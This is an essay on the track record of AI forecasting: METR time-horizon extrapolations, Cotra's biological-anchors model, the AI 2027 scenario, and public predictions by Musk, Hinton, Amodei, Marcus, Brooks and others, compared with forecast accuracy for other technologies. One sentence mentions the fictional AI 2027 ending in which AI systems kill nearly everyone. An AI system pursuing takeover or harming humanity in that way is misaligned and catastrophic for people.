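If the starting value of an extrapolation is wrong by a factor of two, every later value is wrong by the same factor, but an error in the growth rate gets worse with time. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days seems fairly precise, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

| Time ahead | Growth if doubling takes 161 days | Growth if doubling takes 107 days | Ratio |
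|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 times | 11 times | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 23 times | 113 times | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 112 times | 1,200 times | 11 |

The interval covers uncertainty from METR's particular sample of tasks, but not the possibility that the rate changes. New tasks alone can shift the estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and GPT-5's rose. That revision raises the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

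A forecast's error looks smaller when measured by the date of a milestone than by the level reached on a given date. A horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 has to double 7.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. It would get there in December 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, in October 2027 at 131 days, and in May 2029 at 207 days. In December 2026 the slowest forecast would be at only 9 hours, lower than the fastest by a factor of almost twenty, yet the two differ by less than two and a half years on when the horizon reaches 167 hours. A forecast with an error that large in level can still be useful to someone planning for the end of the decade.

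A forecast also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejected a curve that levels off because it saw no slowdown. But the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit to past data is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

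An extrapolation may also be correct for the kind of task it was based on but wrong for other work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research work. From June to October 2026, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and employees may have started giving the agents harder tasks. Still, the trend line predicts performance on tasks like METR's, and applying it to a workplace requires the further assumption that performance there will follow the same trend.

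### The biological-anchors model

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, combined several trends to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, first estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI that could do this with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the answer, so she used rough comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. For others, she assumed a network about as powerful as a brain and varied how long each training task would take, from seconds to years. She weighted these guesses and combined them into one probability distribution.

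The other half of the model projects how much compute a developer could afford:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In this forecast, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that affordable compute exceeds the required amount by that year. The median date was around 2050.

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She also correctly expected AI to keep improving through more compute and steady gains in efficiency. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Crox's figure was 200%. By his comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's inputs and those of a 2023 successor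 to her model implied about 3.6-fold.

Alexander says the model has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at a growth factor of 3.6 a year and 12 years at 10.7. Changing only the efficiency figure from 1.3 to 3.0 reduces the 22 years to 13. Cotra's actual model used a range of requirements and let spending growth slow, so its median was later than this arithmetic gives. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

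The mistaken figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. AlexNet's performance is an easy target, on which efficiency gains look small. Cotra then assumed even slower progress, with a halving roughly every two and a half years, because she thought researchers would find it harder to optimise for a broad goal than for a single benchmark. She said she had spent the least time on this input.

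Several critics had noticed weaknesses in the model early on. David Roodman, reviewing a draft in 2020, objected that it mixed contradictory frameworks (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly continued falls in the price of computing, and briefly added that the efficiency forecast had little support. Marius Hobbhahn argued that ranges would have been more honest than single values for such inputs. Alexander agrees with Hobbhahn, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

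Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the whole method. He expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. Alexander replies that no such break has happened and that the trends have stayed measurable, but grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too generous to Cotra, because estimating the compute AGI needs was always the hard part of the problem and she got it badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, kept its structure but replaced the anchors with his own estimates.

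Neither side can settle that point yet, because the required compute will be known only once someone has built the system. The forecast growth rates can already be checked, and they were too low. Alexander also treats the 2050s as refuted because most forecasters have moved to earlier dates, but this shows only that opinion has changed. Cotra's definition of transformative AI was also demanding, since the technology had to be capable of raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander guesses it is earlier now.

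## Scenarios and public predictions by named people

Cotra published her assumptions as numbers, so other people could later check each one. Most well-known predictions about AI contain much less that can be checked. Scoring a prediction requires a date, a threshold for counting it as correct, and evidence that could show whether the threshold was met.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. He only called it possible, so a longer wait would not prove him wrong, and he gave no test for recognising superintelligence.

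Other predictions have a date but no clear threshold. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that the prediction is hard to evaluate because AI is much better at some things than at others. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a more precise, testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

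A tally of hits and misses is also hard to interpret without stated probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

### A scenario written in 2021

A scenario is a story about the future detailed enough to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote one in August 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He described 2022, then described 2023 assuming his account of 2022 had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

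| Year in the scenario | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | True, just in time: ChatGPT came out on 30 November |
| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close: xAI's Grok 2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | True, but it began in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Largely true, with reasoning models from late 2024 |
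| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late: Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | False |
| 2024 | Many new factories ease the chip shortage | False |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with their own censorship and propaganda | Mostly false |
| 2024 | China's leaders privately expect to annex Taiwan sooner | Cannot be judged |
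| 2024 | A platform trains its news feed to steer users away from hate speech | Cannot be judged from outside |

The claim about longer running times is the most impressive, because in 2021 most attention was on making models larger. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* also credits him with foreseeing that revenue would cover training costs of over $100 million in 2023. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year. The scenario has AI assistants doing serious paid work in 2026 without visibly accelerating economic growth, which looks about right. It is less accurate on politics, mentioning "Harris' election" in 2024, when Donald Trump won.

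*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The fully right share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and the scenario's errors about capabilities tended to be underestimates.

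The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims, such as "The hype is building", were also easy to get right. Kokotajlo's scenario is famous partly because it turned out well, and few people wrote anything as detailed in 2021, so there is no good comparison group. Still, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, which seems fair.

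### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research during 2026, take over coding in early 2027, and improve themselves until they far exceed human ability by the end of that year. In one of two endings, they kill nearly everyone in 2030.

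AI 2027 predicts many figures for specific dates, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is a pace of roughly one third.

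| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead over the nearest competitors, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

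The authors put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. At that speed, events the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come after 32 months, in December 2027. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but the authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concern compute.

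In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase may be because they stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified. They called their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

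The scenario was most clearly too slow on revenue. It predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by September. Averaging can hide this. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant took the authors' grading to mean that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but the figure combined revenue, which was ahead, with valuations, which were behind.

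Outside criticism has mostly concerned the model behind the dates. One version of it assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon would therefore become infinite after 50 months, whether it started at one minute or one hour. A critic objected to this assumption and found several mistakes in the model. The authors paid the critic $500 and promised corrections, but still thought that superhuman coding by 2027 was a serious possibility. They had also published a graph that contained an error. By the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027.

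Another critic countered in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that at the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. These predictions have a deadline, but people could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful or scary.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, but the most likely year can come before the year by which the chance reaches 50%. For example, an event might have a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each later year. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance that the event has happened reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

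Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to a later year would have been a lot of work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at practically all mental tasks.

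| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the winter of 2025–26, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their forecast. Their medians had moved later, by up to three years for Kokotajlo and nearly four for Lifland. But several articles overstated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, and some attributed Lifland's settings in the group's model to Kokotajlo.

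The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point when a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather employ only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

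On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated a pace 1.9 times the old one and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which gives an AI-driven pace of roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old one. The AI 2027 scenario reached that level five months later, so on this measure progress was ahead of the scenario.

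This puts a lot of weight on one measurement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. The August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. That surprise is a reason to doubt the old model, as the authors do, but also to check the new number. Their several methods for predicting 2027 provide little independent confirmation, because they rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

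### Predictions that were too fast

In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

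Hinton's prediction was more accurate about reading images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading work. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

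Musk's predictions about self-driving cars are easier to score. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. No Tesla did so by then. In April 2019 he predicted that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo, a competitor, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so the technology existed on a small scale in the year Musk named. Five years later Waymo had about 2,500 cars.

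On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code, but the first claim was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole. Google, an early user of such tools, reported in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted.

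In October 2025 Amodei said his prediction that AI would write 90% of code had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. In January 2026 a company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% for Anthropic as a whole, which suggests that only some teams had reached 90%. The figure also depends on whether one counts all the lines AI writes, including throwaway scripts, or only those that end up in a product. On the most favourable reading, his prediction was right for his own company or a few months too early. But he was talking about the effect on jobs, so his listeners had good reason to think he meant programmers in general.

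A prediction can miss its deadline and still be useful. Before 2025 began, Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. But if OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations holds, an AI system solved one of the problems about nine months after his deadline and decades before the median date in AI Impacts' survey. Todd makes a similar point about the public statements of AI company leaders. He writes that anyone who assumed that the things they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

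### Predictions that were too slow

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT one of his economics exams, and it got a D. He then bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same exam. Caplan tried a new exam, in case the first had leaked into the training data, and GPT-4 got another A. He is an unusually good example of a sceptic because he set a date and a threshold, and marked the papers himself.

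Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. It gave no date for progress to stop, so its title cannot be scored as a forecast. In March 2024 he predicted more specifically that the year would bring no massive advance, several more models at the level of GPT-4, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, and many companies caught up with GPT-4. But in December OpenAI announced o3, whose improvement on the FrontierMath benchmark was a large advance by most standards.

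Marcus was further off on mathematics. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the recent progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and in late November 2026 Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Their proof is in Lean, and Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

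Marcus has done better with predictions about broad and reliable ability. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and reliably writing long programs without bugs. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025, and he was very probably right. Several of the tasks require better writing or greater reliability than any system had shown by then.

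### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He has graded them every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050. For most items, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Some also have a latest year, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime".

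Rodney Brooks has been right that deployment would be slow, especially for self-driving cars. In 2018, when several companies were promising driverless fleets within a few years, he wrote that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025. At the start of 2025, Waymo's service was open to the public in three. He based his dates on how long it takes to make machines reliable, build factories and replace existing equipment.

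His record on capability is more mixed. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years early on an ordinary reading of the prediction, although its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the chosen point and remote staff help them when they get stuck. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as fulfilling this. The timing was good, but counting them is generous because they are a form of deep learning.

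A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have had an excellent record on robotaxis for years without helping anyone judge when they would arrive. Brooks's dates are much bolder, and he deserves credit for publishing them when investors believed the opposite. Even so, his scorecard is better evidence that others were too optimistic than that his own dates are accurate.

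### Capability and use

These cases suggest that people underestimate how fast AI's capabilities will grow and overestimate how fast its use will spread. Caplan, Marcus on mathematics and the 2021 scenario underestimated capabilities, while Hinton and Musk overestimated adoption. Exceptions on capability include AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified and Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, both from people who already expected very rapid progress.

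The second half does worse against revenue, which measures what customers will pay to use AI. AI 2027 was meant to describe unusually fast progress, yet its revenue figure for September 2026 was only about 60% of what Anthropic was earning. Survey groups also underestimated revenue, and the LEAP panel underestimated the share of work tasks in which people use AI.

The share of US businesses using AI has grown more slowly than OpenAI's revenue. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, an increase of about 2.6 times. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

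The Census figure counts a bakery that uses a chatbot once for a flyer the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Revenue depends mostly on heavy users and on people who pay for their own subscriptions, which is why the two measures can differ this much. Most American firms are small, so the Census figure can stay low while a few industries change a great deal. High spending on AI also doesn't show that the buyer needs fewer employees.

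The forecasts of how AI would be used that failed badly were that it would do a whole job without a person. Hinton expected this for radiologists and Musk for drivers, and both jobs involve physical danger, legal liability and rare situations that a system has to handle correctly. Programming has few of these obstacles. A programmer can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, test its output and undo its mistakes, which may be why Amodei's forecast was off by much less.

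## Why forecasts of AI miss, and whether AI is unusual

Hinton and Musk were wrong mostly about how soon people would use AI systems. Forecasts of capability miss for more mechanical reasons. Forecasters measure progress on an unsuitable scale, assume a growth rate will hold, or leave the milestone vague. Some apparent misses come from how people compile track records. One can tell whether AI is unusually hard to forecast by comparing it with other technologies, for which researchers have tested thousands of forecasts.

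### Percentage points and log-odds

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady progress tends to trace an S-curve, slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Converting the score p to log-odds straightens the curve:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
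| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is almost as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts of early 2025 were too low partly because he failed to appreciate this.

Suppose the best score gains 0.8 in log-odds every six months. Starting at 2%, it goes to 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53%, 71% and 85%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 4% to 9% and adds another five points predicts 14%, but the score reaches 18%. In the upper half of the curve, the same method gives forecasts that are too high. After the rise from 53% to 71%, adding another 18 points gives 89%, but the score only reaches 85%.

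The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 41% during 2025. Adding the same number of points again gives 79% for the end of 2026, while adding the same gain in log-odds gives 96%. The best score had already reached 94% by September. But the accuracy of the log-odds forecast depends on starting from 2%. If the starting score is instead the 25% or so that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, both methods give a little under 60%, which is far too low. Log-odds account for the way gains shrink as scores approach 100%, but the forecaster still has to estimate the growth rate. They also assume that a perfect system would score 100%, which may be impossible if some questions are faulty.

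### When a new method changes the growth rate

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress that takes a lot of work and money, which it calls "grind", from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video game studios, for example, often miss their release dates but rarely by an absurd margin, even though games take a good deal of creative work. Insight is much harder to date. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved for a century and a half. Mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

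AI has advanced through both grind and insight. Buying more chips is grind, and training compute grew fairly steadily for years. The training methods behind reasoning models were closer to an insight, and they appear to have raised the pace of progress in 2024. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old one, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the two.

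That was a sensible hedge, but errors in a growth rate compound. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A forecast of 26-fold, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, will be off by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend continues. A forecaster who picks one trend will be either correct or off by a factor of about six.

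### What counts as reaching a milestone

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found that many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast predicted "high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

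Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The checkers found two sources, which had figures for other years but not for 2000, so they had to guess.

The same forecast can score very badly or very well depending on the threshold for success. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct and the September 2026 announcement counts as a solution, his Brier score is 0.86. If the Clay Institute has to accept the proof first, its two-year waiting period rules out success by the deadline, and his score is 0.005. AI Impacts' surveys showed that even with a fixed definition, respondents' answers can depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability.

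### Several misses with one cause

Four AI results in the 2022 tournament surprised the superforecasters. They did badly, but the evidence against them is closer to one bad miss than to four, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which is too low to attribute to bad luck. If one cause decided all four results, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

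A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two questions. If ρ were 0.8, for example, four questions would be worth 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth 1.25. A high value is plausible for AI benchmarks, since Ruan's team found that a single combined score explains about 80% of the variation between models. Adding more benchmarks to a forecasting contest may therefore add very little evidence about who forecasts well. This applies to successful forecasts as well as failed ones. Anyone who expected rapid progress in 2025 would have looked good on most of that year's benchmarks, even without insight into the individual tests.

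### Which forecasts get a score

Forecasts that people can score early are a biased sample of all forecasts. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala could identify 15 failed predictions of human-level AI, all of which had been too early. Predictions could not yet have failed in any other way, since one that gave a date of 2100 could not be wrong yet. Scoring benchmark forecasts before their deadline has the opposite effect, making underestimates easier to find. The 2022 tournament also gives only a partial sample, since only the questions with the nearest dates have known outcomes.

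People who review forecasts also choose which ones to include. Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of examples, with supporters listing old predictions that came true and skeptics listing embarrassing ones.

Many reviewers also have a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI counts against his numbers but supports his general position. He considers about three of the article's rough figures on track and three or four too slow.

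Forecasters can reasonably score their own predictions if readers can check the scores. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the first of his yearly reviews, Brooks (2019) left his original post unedited, typos included, and copied its tables with an extra column for updates. An outside reviewer has less to gain but still has to make judgement calls. Levermore, who scored other people's forecasts, changed two of his verdicts after readers objected.

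### Technological progress as a random walk

The best test of trend forecasts on other technologies comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the log cost changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock nₜ. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line and treat every departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, an unexpectedly good year shifts all later years too. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The expected squared error, measured in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is:

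((m − 1) / (m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from small errors in the estimated drift, and it is the larger of the two at long horizons. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the size of a typical shock.

| Years ahead | Squared error with 5 years of data | Squared error with 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
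| 5 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 19 |
| 20 | 200 | 52 |

To test this, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, many chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five yearly changes up to that point, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

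The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks were not independent. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence. It is better evidence that a single value fitted nearly all of the 20 horizons. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data were sparse.

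Trends sometimes break, and the forecast errors include these breaks, but they were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

The test makes trend forecasting look slightly better than it would in practice. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop. On the other hand, some of their data were poor. Television sets, for example, got much better as well as cheaper, but the price data don't reflect the gain in quality.

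### How AI compares on speed

In these data, the faster a technology improves, the larger its shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is:

size of a typical shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

Both quantities are in natural logarithms. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, which is an improvement of 0.40 on this scale. That is between the rates for laser diodes (0.36) and computer memory (0.45), so this input to AI seems to be improving at an ordinary rate for hardware.

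METR's time horizon improves much faster. The long-run pace METR had found by early 2025, a doubling every 207 days, is an improvement of 1.22 a year. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the collection, improved by 0.84. For a rate of 1.22, the line gives a typical shock of 0.95, so a forecast one year ahead would normally be wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Extrapolating the 207-day pace to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 3.2 hours, but METR measured about 12, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8. That error is larger than usual, but not extraordinary for something that improves so quickly.

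The calculation is rough because it extends the line beyond the data, the line depends heavily on a handful of fast-improving technologies, and a time horizon is not a cost. Still, it suggests that much of what seems unusually hard about forecasting AI comes from how fast AI improves. A forecaster who expects AI benchmarks to be as predictable as the price of milk will be overconfident.

AI also seems to differ in having a less stable growth rate. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, which suggests that the underlying growth rates were fairly stable. For METR's horizon, forecasts based on data since 2024 have been more accurate than those based on the full series. But this is a single break in a series of only seven years, and solar prices also left their trend for several years in the early 2000s.

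### Which methods worked for other technologies

Most forecasts use methods other than extrapolating a cost series. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked published predictions made with many methods and recorded nine attributes of each, including the method and how far ahead it looked. Only these two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they looked less far ahead.

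The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Several forecasts about AI methods fit this pattern, such as Efros's bet on learning without labels, which was right about the direction but about four years too early.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related report that one of Fye's co-authors, Carie Mullins, wrote for the US Department of Defense in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods were more accurate than a theoretical random guess, but the team could not predict from the recorded attributes which individual forecasts would be accurate.

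I would not be surprised if question choice explained part of the advantage of quantitative methods.

Forecasters use such methods where good data exist, and those questions may be easier. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so the comparison can't show whether the methods or the easier questions explain the result. Muehlhauser also finds the study's model of random guessing unconvincing. He commissioned a follow-up, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which aimed to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from as well.

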